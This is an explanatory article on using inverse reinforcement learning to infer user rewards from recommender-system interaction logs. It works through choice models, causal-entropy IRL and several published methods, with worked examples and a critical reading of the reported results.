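# Inferring what users want from their behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning in recommender systems

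## Interaction logs, rewards and whose choices are being explained

Recommender systems decide which videos, products, songs or articles to show each user of a website or app. They learn mainly from behaviour, including what people click, how long they watch, what they buy and what they scroll past. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a *reward function* from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each act in each situation, with high numbers for whatever the behaviour was apparently meant to achieve. The early successes of IRL were in control problems. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known case in which researchers inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

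Since at least 2019, researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to recommender systems, hoping to learn what users want without asking them. Surveys are expensive and most people do not answer them, whereas logs of users' behaviour already exist. An inferred reward can also become the objective of the next recommender, which will then optimise for any mistakes in it.

An interaction log records both what the user chose to click and what the recommender chose to show. IRL will produce a reward for either set of choices, so much depends on whose choices the reward explains, though this is easy to overlook.

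### One short session

Take a woman who opens a video app in the evening, sees three pages and leaves. The platform stores something like this:

| Page | Items shown | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baking bread, football highlights, election news | Clicks the bread video |
| 2 | Pasta recipe, chess lesson, stand-up comedy | Clicks nothing, asks for more |
| 3 | Birthday cake, cycling race, weather report | Closes the app |

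These rows are an *interaction log*, a record of what a system showed a user and how the user responded. The three items on a page form its *display set*. She can choose only from that set, so the log doesn't show whether she would have much preferred something else in the catalogue.

A user's clicks, skips and exits are *implicit feedback*, meaning behaviour that somebody else has to interpret. A star rating or a survey answer is explicit, because the person giving it means it as a judgement. Recommender logs consist overwhelmingly of implicit feedback. KuaiRand-Pure, a research dataset from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, holds about 1.44 million interactions between 27,285 users and 7,551 videos, and records clicks, long views, likes, follows, comments and forwards. *GraphRAG-IRL* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a recent attempt to apply IRL to this log, treated a click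 as a positive response, which made 38.5% of the interactions positive.

### The session as a decision process

Researchers model the session as a sequence of decisions using a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has five parts, usually written $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of *states*, each a description of the situation at the moment of choice. $A$ is the set of *actions* available to the decision-maker. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. $R$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives rewards less weight the later they come.

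"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. The modeller decides what to include. *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) defines the state as the ordered list of the user's past clicks. Under that definition, the woman's skip on page two leaves her state unchanged when she reaches page three. *MTRec* (2025), another recommendation method, includes every displayed item and every response, so the state can reflect the failure of the pasta recipe.

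A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the reward it can expect to collect over time, after discounting:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward on page one counts in full, the same reward on page two counts for 0.9 of its size, and on page three for 0.81. A decision-maker with a factor near 0 cares only about the next response, but as the factor approaches 1, the slow effects of showing a person one thing rather than another count for more.

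*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is the search for a high-value policy by trial and error. It takes the reward as given, so somebody has to supply one.

### Rewards set by hand

The simplest way to supply rewards is for the designer to write a small table that gives +1 for a click and either 0 or −1 for no click. Take the woman's session, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If everything except a click scores 0, the session is worth 1. If the skip on page two scores −1 and the exit scores 0, it is worth 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. If the exit also scores −1, the total falls to −0.71, even though she may have closed the app because her bus came rather than because page three bored her. The designer's choice of scores can therefore change the session's value from positive to negative without any change in her behaviour.

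Chen, Li and colleagues object that a ±1 reward may not reflect a user's preferences over different items. A click on something she mildly fancied scores the same as a click on the video she had hoped to find. The sign can also be wrong. *MTRec* gives the example of a person who clicks a news story for its headline and feels uncomfortable after reading it, and of another who skips a video because she has already seen something similar on a different platform. The hand-set reward credits the system for a bad experience in the first case and penalises a topic the user likes in the second.

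Designers know this, and they usually respond by counting more kinds of behaviour. *KuaiRecV2* (2026), a recommendation benchmark, trains models on a reward of the form $\sum_b \alpha_b R_b$, where $\alpha_b$ is a weight and $b$ runs over long views, likes, forwards, comments, searches, visits to a creator's profile and a negative reaction labelled "hate". Someone still has to decide how many likes a comment is worth. X, formerly Twitter, published the working weights of its feed on 13 August 2026, and copying the link to a post counted for 40 times as much as liking it, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report on a Russian security news site. Ranking posts is slightly different from rewarding an RL policy, but in both cases the weights set how much one behaviour counts relative to another.

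Such rates are hard to accept as measurements of what people want. Platforms change them often. Twitter released an earlier version of its code in 2023, and the file of weights had already changed once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, though what users wanted presumably had not. Designers also can't easily check a rate against the facts. Robotics researchers can see whether a robot stood up, but *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) observes that a recommender's designers have no such direct check on satisfaction, only sparse and noisy signs that take days or weeks to arrive.

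Some recommenders learn from rewards that are not designed to measure what users want. The *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a shopping recommender that learns partly from a "business score", which its designers compute by formula from customers' behaviour. They report its online tests partly in GMV, the total value of goods sold, which the shop has much more reason to care about than its customers do.

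### Turning the problem round

The difficulty of specifying a reward is older than recommender research. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses motorway driving as an example. A competent driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb, a slight preference for the middle lane and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed they could write down the weights. They report that, in practice, engineers adjusted a reward by hand until the behaviour looked right. If engineers can recognise the behaviour they want, it makes some sense to start from that behaviour.

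Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers rewards from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary RL. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as extracting the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process (MDP). In the slightly looser form that Arora and Doshi use, the inputs are an MDP without its reward and a set of trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions, and the output is the reward that best explains the trajectories. Whoever produced the trajectories is called the *expert*. The term comes from settings with pilots and skilled drivers and overstates the skill of an ordinary user of a recommender system, but in the technical sense the user is an expert whenever a method tries to explain their behaviour.

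The problem as stated has no unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the user's, so any usable method needs a further criterion for choosing between explanations.

People infer rewards from behaviour for two reasons, which Ramachandran and Amir distinguished in a 2007 paper. Some want the reward itself, for example to learn a person's preferences. Others want a policy that performs as well as the expert, and infer the reward as a step towards it. This second aim is called *apprenticeship learning*, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm shows that it can be achieved without recovering the expert's true reward.

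They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. In driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. A policy's *feature expectations* are the totals of each feature it accumulates, discounted as before. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats two steps. It looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then uses ordinary RL to find the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights put the expert more than a small margin $\epsilon$ ahead. Some mixture of the collected policies then has nearly the same feature expectations as the expert. Since a policy's value is the weights times its feature expectations, the mixture also does nearly as well as the expert under the true weights,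 whatever they are.

That last clause is both the strength of the method and the reason to be careful with it. Suppose the expert is the recommender that filled the woman's three pages, and one feature records whether a page includes a cooking video. All three pages did, so the discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. An apprentice recommender that also puts cooking on every page matches this total exactly. It would do so whether the original recommender showed cooking because she enjoys it, because such videos are cheap to license, or because a saucepan maker had paid. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the expert's underlying reward.

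Generative variants of IRL build on the *generative adversarial network*, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. It consists of two models trained against each other. A *generator* turns random noise into artificial examples, and a *discriminator* receives a mixture of real and artificial examples and estimates the probability that each is real. The discriminator is trained to improve these estimates, while the generator is trained to make them worse. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is $D(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ are the frequencies of $x$ among real and generated examples. If a pattern of clicks were three times as common in real sessions as in generated ones, the best discriminator would give it a 3/4 probability of being real. If the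 generator reproduces the real frequencies exactly, the probability is 1/2 for every example and the discriminator cannot tell the two kinds apart. In IRL, a discriminator trained to tell expert behaviour from imitation produces a score that can stand in for a reward nobody has specified.

### The user's choices or the recommender's

None of this machinery settles who the expert is. In *user-centric inference* the decision-maker is the user, who picks from the display set, and the method estimates the reward that would account for her picks. In *system-centric inference* the decision-maker is the recommender, which picks what to display, and the behaviour to explain is that of some recommender thought to be good. *MTRec* draws this contrast explicitly and places itself on the user's side of it. Here is page two of the session under both descriptions:

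| | User-centric inference | System-centric inference |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The woman | The recommender |
| State | Her history so far, with pasta, chess and comedy on offer | Her history so far, with the catalogue to choose from |
| Action | Clicking nothing | Showing pasta, chess and comedy |
| Expert | The woman, through her logged choices | A recommender that somebody has judged good |
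| Meaning of the reward | What her choices maximise, by hypothesis | What the good recommender's pages maximise, by hypothesis |

In the left-hand column, the reward has to explain her skip, which taken at face value means she preferred doing nothing to watching any of the three videos. In the right-hand column, the skip is part of the recommender's environment, like a gust of wind in the helicopter problem. A good model of the environment has to predict the skip, but the reward only has to explain why the recommender chose those three videos. A catalogue the size of KuaiRand-Pure offers about 72 billion possible sets of three.

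A *user reward*, in the strict sense, is the function that a method supposes the user's own choices maximise, and only the left-hand column yields one. For example, the same woman might use two recommenders, one built to maximise viewing time and the other to maximise sales of kitchenware, with each in turn treated as the expert. She would respond to any given page in the same way whichever system produced it. System-centric inference gives a reward that is high for pages that keep her watching if the first recommender is the expert, and for pages that sell pans if the second is. This difference cannot describe her, because nothing about her differs between the two cases. User-centric inference ought to do better, because it treats the recommenders only as suppliers of the menus she chooses from. If its model of her choices is right, both logs are evidence about the same function, though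 they may cover different items.

Papers do not always distinguish the user's choices from the recommender's. The abstract of *Generative Inverse Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Recommendation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes a method, InvRec, that extracts the reward "from user's behaviors", but the expert in the experiments is a recommender network that the researchers had already trained in a simulated shop.

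In a more recent case, the expert is a large language model (LLM). Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Static LLM Policies*, had an LLM plan recommendations, make them, criticise them and reflect on the results, all inside a simulator learned from logged data. They then trained a discriminator to tell the LLM's recommendations from those of a smaller policy, and rewarded the smaller policy for recommendations that looked like the LLM's. The part of the reward that comes from IRL therefore measures resemblance to a particular LLM. Users' responses enter through the simulator's own reward model, which the method uses to give more weight to the better demonstrations.

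Such a measure can have practical value. Zhang and colleagues wanted it because calling an LLM for every recommendation is slow, while a small policy that has acquired much of the LLM's skill can answer quickly. Arora and Doshi give a more general reason for learning a reward instead of copying the expert's behaviour directly: a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward often still applies. Both benefits come from having a good recommender to learn from and do not depend on knowing what any user wants.

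The two kinds of reward would be the same if the expert recommender already maximised the user's own reward. That is a factual question about the recommender, and the business score in the MARS report is a fair reason not to assume that it does. Chen, Li and colleagues instead estimate a reward from users' choices and give it to a new recommender as its objective. They state their assumption that the system's reward is the same as the user's utility, and add that the company's benefit could also be included. Designers are free to choose a future system's objective in this way, but doing so does not justify treating an existing system's choices as evidence about its users.

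Treating the user as the expert raises its own problems, including one with the display set. Liang and colleagues take a user-centric reading, in which each user's next positive item is the expert's action. But they compare that item with randomly drawn alternatives, whereas the definition requires the items that were actually on the page. In the woman's case, the method might infer that she preferred the bread video to a documentary about glaciers that she never saw and so never turned down. The result would still be an estimate of her reward, but it would be based partly on a choice she did not make.

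The other problem is the assumption that the observed behaviour comes from an expert. Ng and Russell posed the problem for optimal behaviour, and Abbeel and Ng relaxed this only to an expert who tries to maximise a reward but may not succeed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a film service whose user is still finding out which films she likes, and has to watch some bad ones to do so. Her early log includes some experiments, and a method that assumes she already knew her taste when she made each choice will infer that she likes films she was only trying out.

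## Reward as an explanation of the user's choices

People do not always pick the same item from the same page. Suppose the woman in the video app clicks the bread video on Monday and the football on Thursday, from identical pages and with an identical history. If she always takes the best option, no reward function can account for both clicks unless it rates the two videos exactly equal. Most IRL methods for recommender systems therefore assume something weaker, that a higher reward makes an item a likelier choice. The usual formula is the *maximum entropy choice model*. It gives the probability of picking item $i$ from a display set $\mathcal{A}$ as

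$$P(i \mid \mathcal{A}) = \frac{\exp(\eta\, r_i)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \exp(\eta\, r_j)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of item $i$ and $\eta$ is a positive number that sets how closely choices follow rewards. Economists know the same formula as the conditional or multinomial *logit* model, and machine learning researchers call it a softmax.

### One page with four options

Page one of her session offered bread, football and election news, and she could also click nothing, which counts as a fourth option. Let the rewards be 2, 1, 0 and 0, with $\eta = 1$:

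| Option | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking bread | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 |
| Football highlights | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| Election news | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| No click | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The exponentials add up to 12.11, and each option's probability is its exponential divided by that total. Increasing $\eta$ to 2 raises the bread video's probability to 0.85. At $\eta = 0$ the rewards have no effect, and every option has a probability of 0.25.

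Inference uses the formula in reverse, to estimate rewards from observed choices. Dividing one probability by another cancels the shared total, and taking the logarithm gives $\log(P_i/P_j) = \eta\,(r_i - r_j)$. Suppose 1,000 visits to this page produced 610 clicks on bread, 224 on football and 83 on election news, with 83 visits ending without a click. Then $\log(610/224)$ is 1.00 and $\log(610/83)$ is 1.99, close to the true differences of 1 and 2. This method recovers only the differences between rewards, because adding 5 to every reward would not change the probabilities, so researchers often fix the reward of "no click" at zero. They also cannot separate $\eta$ from the size of the rewards using the click data.

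No user sees the same page a thousand times, so in practice researchers write the reward as a function of features of the item and the user. They then use *maximum likelihood* estimation to look for the parameters that make all the logged choices together most probable. Because items and users share these parameters, a click on bread can count as evidence about pizza dough, or about another user with similar habits.

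The "no click" option needs care because visits without a response can make up most of a recommender's traffic. *Collaborative Competitive filtering II* (2012) handles them with a "reserve utility", a threshold that an item must exceed before the user responds. That model is a multinomial logit for recommender choices and predates the IRL papers on recommendation by several years.

### Where the randomness comes from

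There are two standard ways to derive the formula. One supposes that the user chooses her own probabilities $p$ to maximise expected reward plus a bonus for variety:

$$\sum_i p_i r_i + \frac{1}{\eta} H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

$H$ is the *entropy*, which is zero when one option is certain and largest when all are equally likely. On page one, always clicking bread scores 2 for reward and 0 for entropy, a total of 2. Clicking at random scores 0.75 + 1.39 = 2.14. The probabilities in the table score 1.44 + 1.05 = 2.49, the maximum possible. This maximum always equals $\frac{1}{\eta}\log \sum_i \exp(\eta r_i)$, which appears several times below.

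The other derivation uses random shocks instead of a bonus. Each time the user looks at a page, she multiplies each option's reward by $\eta$, adds an independent random shock, and takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks follow a *Gumbel* distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the first derivation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) extends the equivalence to sequences of choices and concludes that the two accounts cannot be distinguished from any record of behaviour.

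They still mean different things, and researchers disagree about what the randomness represents. Chen and colleagues, who built the generative adversarial user model discussed below, interpret it as exploration. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) treats departures from the best option as random mistakes. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) follows the econometric reading, in which the shock is the part of the user's utility that the analyst cannot observe. The woman clicks election news on one visit in twelve, and the model gives that click a probability of 0.08 whatever the reason for it. Her thumb may have slipped, in which case the click was worth nothing to her, or it may have been the best choice on the page because her cousin was standing for the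 council.

Of the three interpretations, exploration seems to fit least well. Someone who is exploring tends to choose unfamiliar items, like the film viewer in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, but Gumbel shocks have the same distribution for familiar and new items, so they don't favour new ones.

### Similar items on one page

Under the logit model, bread is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as football, whatever else is on the page. Economists call this property the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and it fails badly when two options are nearly the same. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives an example. If people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats, the model predicts half for each. If "feline" is added as a third option, the model predicts a third for each, even though adding a synonym for "cat" should not reduce the share of people who prefer dogs.

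Recommenders often show similar items together. Suppose page one had a second, almost identical bread video, and the viewers who wanted bread split evenly between the two. Each bread video would get about 0.305 of the choices, and football would keep its 0.224. The inferred gap between bread and football would fall from 1 to $\log(0.305/0.224)$, or about 0.31, even though nobody's taste had changed. A recommender that habitually groups similar videos would therefore make its users' favourite subjects look less favoured than they are.

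The form of the noise also matters when no items are duplicates. Krause and Oosterhuis compare the logit with the exponomial model on items with utilities 3, 1 and 2. When only the first two are on offer, both models predict that they receive 88.1% and 11.9% of choices. When the third is added, it receives 24.5% under either model, but the weakest item's share falls to 9.0% under the logit and 5.3% under the exponomial. An analyst who fits the wrong model will misjudge how much people like the weaker items.

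Krause and Oosterhuis's proposed remedy is to estimate the shape of the noise from the log along with the preferences. On synthetic data, their method recovered preferences whichever choice model had generated the clicks, while the fixed models did well only when their assumptions were right. The method still assumes that the shocks to different items are independent, so it would not solve the problem of the two bread videos. It also needs logs that record what else was on the page. Such logs have become more common, and Krause and Oosterhuis mention one from the Norwegian marketplace finn.no.

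### Choices that look ahead

So far we have treated each page on its own, but people sometimes click on an option because of what it leads to. For example, a page might offer a funny clip and the first part of a baking course. The clip has a reward of 1 and leads to a page where both options have a reward of 0. Part one of the course has a reward of 0 and leads to a page where the user can watch part two, for a reward of 3, or leave, for a reward of 0. The session ends after this second choice.

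*Maximum causal entropy IRL* extends the choice model to such cases. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, derived a recursion that, with $\eta = 1$, takes this form:

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, counting the reward now and everything expected later. $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, and $s'$ is the next state. The user picks $a$ with probability $\exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$, which is the earlier formula with $Q$ in place of $r$. Researchers call these the *soft* value equations because the logarithm of summed exponentials replaces the maximum used in ordinary reinforcement learning. This soft maximum exceeds the ordinary one by at most the logarithm of the number of options.

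In the example, the dull page has the value $\log 2 = 0.69$ and the page with part two has the value $\log(e^3 + 1) = 3.05$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $Q$ is 1 + 0.62 = 1.62 for the clip and 0 + 2.74 = 2.74 for the course, so the user starts the course about three times in four. An analyst who ignored the page that follows each choice would conclude that part one is more rewarding than the clip by 1.12, when it is less rewarding by 1. The second equation corrects this by subtracting the discounted value of that next page.

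To learn a reward from a log, an algorithm starts with arbitrary feature weights, works backwards through the equations to get the policy they imply, and compares that policy's feature totals with those in the log. It then moves the weights in the direction of the difference and repeats. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship method also matches feature totals, but usually many policies match them. Of these policies, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest *causal entropy*, the discounted sum of the entropies of each action given what the agent knew when it acted. They prove that this choice minimises the worst-case error in predicting actions, measured by the logarithm of the probability the model gave each action. Gleave and Toyer show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the procedure is also maximum likelihood estimation.

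"Causal" means that the user chooses without knowing the future. In the earlier plain maximum entropy IRL, the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Gleave and Toyer explain that this goes wrong when outcomes are uncertain, because it implies that the user likes risk. Suppose a click leads to a page with reward 5 one time in ten and otherwise to a page with reward 0. The click's expected value, ignoring discounting, is 0.5. The trajectory version would value it at $\log(0.1\,e^5 + 0.9)$, about 2.76, almost as if the user could choose which page appears.

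The main practical advantage of the causal entropy method is that it tolerates flawed behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues tested it on five short flights of a simulated hovering helicopter, which they generated by adding noise to a good controller's actions. No reward makes these noisy flights optimal, and a method that relied on finding one produced a poor controller. The controller they derived from the causal entropy reward flew at least as well as the demonstrations.

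Econometricians had been estimating the same model since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*, with Gumbel shocks in place of the entropy bonus. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) calls the equivalence a folk theorem.

When applied to a recommender, the sequential model assumes that the user knows the probability of each page that might follow a click, because the second equation takes an expectation over those pages. This is a strong assumption. Unlike a chess player, who knows roughly what a move will lead to, a viewer has only a vague idea of what a platform will show her next, and the platform may change its algorithm overnight. Perhaps for this reason, some of the methods that recommender researchers call IRL leave out the second equation.

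### The generative adversarial user model

In the model that Chen and colleagues published in 2019, for example, the user reacts to each page by maximising the reward of that page alone. Her history affects what she likes, but only the recommender looks ahead, in a separate step afterwards.

The model has three parts. The first turns the user's past clicks into a state. Each clicked item is represented by a list of numbers describing its features, and a small network takes weighted combinations of the most recent ones, with weights that depend on how long ago each click came. Chen and colleagues also tried an LSTM, a network that reads the clicks in order. The second part is a reward network, which takes the state and the features of one item and returns a number, $r_\theta(s,a)$. Because the state is an input, a song's reward can rise after the user discovers the singer and fall once the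 user has heard too much of that singer. The third part, the behaviour model $\pi_\alpha$, takes the same inputs and gives the probability that the user chooses each item in the display set, which always includes "no click" as an extra item.

The behaviour model acts as the generator of a generative adversarial network, producing imitation clicks, and the reward network acts as the discriminator. Chen and colleagues train them on one objective:

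$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\alpha} \; \sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\alpha}[r_\theta(s_t, a)] - \tfrac{1}{\eta} R(\pi_\alpha) \Big) - \sum_t r_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the item she actually clicked on page $t$, and $R$ is a *regulariser*, a penalty that keeps the behaviour model from putting all its probability on one item. Training alternates between the two networks. A step on $\alpha$ shifts the imitation clicks towards items with high reward. A step on $\theta$ lowers the reward of the imitation clicks and raises the reward of the real ones. If training succeeds, the real clicks end up with about as much reward as any imitation could get.

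With an entropy regulariser, $R = -H$, most of this apparatus turns out to be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues state the result as their Lemma 2, and the proof is short. Hold the reward network fixed. On each page the behaviour model then faces the problem of expected reward plus a variety bonus, whose solution is the softmax and whose maximum is $\frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_a \exp(\eta\, r_\theta(s_t,a))$. Putting that value into the objective removes $\alpha$ altogether:

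$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_t \Big( \tfrac{1}{\eta} \log \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_t} \exp(\eta\, r_\theta(s_t,a)) - r_\theta(s_t,a_t) \Big)$$

Each term, multiplied by $\eta$, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the logit model gives to the real click. For example, if the woman clicks bread on page one, the term is 2.49 − 2 = 0.49, and $-\log 0.61$ is also 0.49. Minimising the sum therefore fits a conditional logit model by maximum likelihood, with rewards that come from a neural network. The proof assumes that the behaviour model is flexible enough to give the best response on every page.

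Chen and colleagues also tried a regulariser that penalises the sum of squared probabilities. On page one, with the same rewards and $\eta = 1$, the best response is then 0.75 for bread, 0.25 for football and exactly zero for the other two options. Ordinary maximum likelihood cannot fit a model that gives some clicks zero probability, because one such click in the log would make the likelihood zero. Regularisers other than entropy generally have no ready formula for the best response, so the two networks have to be trained against each other. This can be unstable, so Chen and colleagues start from the entropy solution. In three random splits of data from Yelp, a site for reviewing businesses, the squared penalty raised the share of correct top predictions from about 73% to 73.5%, 78.8% and 76.1%. This is decent evidence that the form of the noise matters, though it comes from only one dataset.

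### How well it predicted clicks

Chen and colleagues used the entropy regulariser for their main comparison on six datasets. Their results are therefore evidence about a neural logit model with a memory of past clicks, and provide little evidence about adversarial training itself.

None of the public datasets recorded what else the user could have chosen, so Chen and colleagues reconstructed display sets for the test. For each film that a MovieLens user rated, they added 39 others released at about the same time, assuming these were the alternatives in the cinema. For the music service Last.fm they used the nine songs with the nearest timestamps, and for Yelp the nine nearest businesses. Only the news data from the company Ant Financial came with real display sets, of about five articles each. The measure is precision at 1, the share of test pages on which the user chose the item that the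 model ranked first.

| Dataset | Best version of the adversarial user model | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 67.4% | 66.7% |
| Last.fm (songs) | 24.1% | 21.4% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Taobao (shopping) | 35.9% | 35.7% |
| YooChoose (shopping) | 52.9% | 61.3% |
| Ant Financial (news) | 42.1% | 41.9% |

Chen and colleagues describe their model as significantly better than the alternatives, which seems to overstate their results. It clearly won on Last.fm and clearly lost on YooChoose, and the other four results are within a percentage point. The method that won on YooChoose treats each item as a separate yes-or-no decision and ignores competition within the page, so modelling the user as choosing among the items on a page did not help there.

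A comparison with an earlier logit model supports the approach more strongly. That model accounts for the other items on the page but treats each page as independent of the last. It scored 15.4% on Last.fm and 37.7% on the Ant Financial news dataset, against 24.1% and 41.9% for the simpler version of the adversarial user model. Using past clicks seems to have helped considerably on those two datasets.

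### Whether the learned reward made better recommendations

Chen and colleagues wanted both to predict clicks and to obtain a reward that a recommender could optimise instead of the hand-set ±1.

The recommender has to choose a whole page at once, and 1,000 candidates allow more than eight trillion five-item pages. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the items one at a time. A first network scores each candidate by the best page that could be built around it, a second scores the remaining candidates given the first pick, and so on. Choosing five items this way takes about 5,000 evaluations.

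Testing on live users was not possible, so a second user model, fitted to the clicks of 1,000 people on the news platform, served as the test audience. The recommenders were trained on a model of 2,500 other people. Click-through rate (CTR) here means clicks divided by pages shown.

| Reward used in training | CTR, three items a page | CTR, five items a page |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from users' choices | 0.74 | 0.77 |
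| Plain ±1 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Each figure has a margin of about 0.03. Chen and colleagues write that the learned reward gives a higher CTR than the ±1 reward, but their results show this only for three items a page. With five, the two are level. They are also nearly level on accumulated user reward, at 25.36 and 25.15, even though the test model scores reward with the kind of function that only the learned-reward recommender had trained on.

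The setting should have favoured the learned reward. The test audience was a fitted model of the same type as the training audience, so its members chose by a reward network and a softmax, and nobody knows whether people do. A tie under those conditions is a weak result. Simulated audiences of this kind are still useful for training recommenders in advance. When Chen and colleagues let recommenders adapt to the test audience, one that had not first been trained on a user model needed about 100,000 interactions to match one that had.

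### A softmax under another name

GraphRAG-IRL (Liang et al., April 2026) starts from the conclusion of Lemma 2 and fits a reward network by maximum likelihood under the softmax. Liang and colleagues describe this loss as formally equivalent to one-step maximum entropy IRL, and note that statisticians use the same expression in survival analysis. They are correct, but this also means that any recommender with a softmax loss over candidate items is doing one-step IRL, and there are many such recommenders.

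The system's novelty is in its features and reranking step rather than its loss. Liang and colleagues build a graph that links items to categories and user-written tags. From this graph and from users with similar tastes, they compute four extra features, including the share of similar users who liked a candidate and the number of tags the candidate has in common with the user's history. After the reward network ranks the candidates, an LLM reorders the top 20 using a short profile of the user, and the system blends the two rankings.

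In the test, each user has one item that he or she really liked next, hidden among 99 drawn at random. The score, NDCG@10, is 1 if the system ranks the real item first, falls as the item slips down the list, and is 0 outside the top ten. These are the averages before any LLM is involved:

| Method | MovieLens | KuaiRand-Pure |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by popularity | 0.198 | 0.265 |
| Logistic regression | 0.223 | 0.301 |
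| IRL, linear reward | 0.222 | 0.300 |
| IRL, neural reward | 0.237 | 0.336 |
| IRL, neural reward and graph features | 0.258 | 0.351 |

Logistic regression scores each item by itself. IRL with a linear reward uses the same features but adds a choice model, which compares the candidates. The two methods' results are practically identical, so the choice model on its own added almost nothing here. Results improved when a neural network replaced the linear reward, but it is unclear whether the network would have done as well without the choice model. Liang and colleagues attribute the gain in one passage to the network "rather than the IRL formulation alone", and in another to the comparison between candidates. The obvious check is to train the same network on one item at a time. Their ablation study, which removes parts of the system in turn, has a row for removing the comparison, but its figures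 are identical to those in the row for removing the network, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

Popularity alone also achieves most of the performance of logistic regression on KuaiRand-Pure. The real item must have appeared on the user's screen at some point, while most of the 99 others probably never did, and platforms show popular videos more often. The reward network may therefore be partly learning what Kuaishou tends to display.

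How much the LLM helped depended heavily on the prompt and the dataset. On KuaiRand-Pure, an LLM that received only descriptions of the videos lowered the score from 0.351 to 0.246. With the user's profile added, the full system reached 0.354, barely above the original ranking's score. The gain was larger on a bigger MovieLens dataset, where the best of four LLMs raised the score from 0.292 to 0.341.

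### Inferring a reward, then changing the system

Interactive System Optimizer (ISO) treats the user as someone who looks ahead. Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, designed it for search engines, digital assistants and recommenders. They define a system's quality as the most reward a user could collect by using it.

ISO alternates between two decision processes. In the first, the user acts and the system is her environment, and maximum entropy IRL estimates her reward from her logged behaviour. In the second, the system acts and the user is its environment. The system's state is the user's current page and her latest action, its action is the next page to show, and the user's policy determines how she reacts. RL then finds a better rule for choosing the next page, still using the user's reward. Users adapt to the changed system,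 and the cycle starts again with new logs. Some constraints apply throughout, so a travel site, for instance, cannot jump from a first search to the payment page.

Li and colleagues tested ISO on simulated systems with 64 states and four user actions, in which a random quarter of the states carried a reward of 1. They varied the number of states that could follow each action and averaged over 40 systems. The figures are the value to the user before and after about 100 cycles:

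| Possible next states | Original system | Optimised with the true reward | Optimised with the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.92 | 4.08 | 3.86 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 4.21 | 4.04 |
| 32 | 1.50 | 4.21 | 2.45 |

The inferred reward delivered most of the available improvement with 2 or 8 possible next states, but about a third with 32. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of possible trajectories. Their use of the plain trajectory version of maximum entropy IRL probably contributed too, because it implicitly favours risk-taking and outcomes depend much more on chance with 32 possible next states.

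With 8 possible next states, ISO raised the value from 1.98 to 3.41 even when 60% of the sessions came from a user who did the opposite of what the reward encouraged. It is hard to see why a method that assumes behaviour reflects what users want would still work on these sessions.

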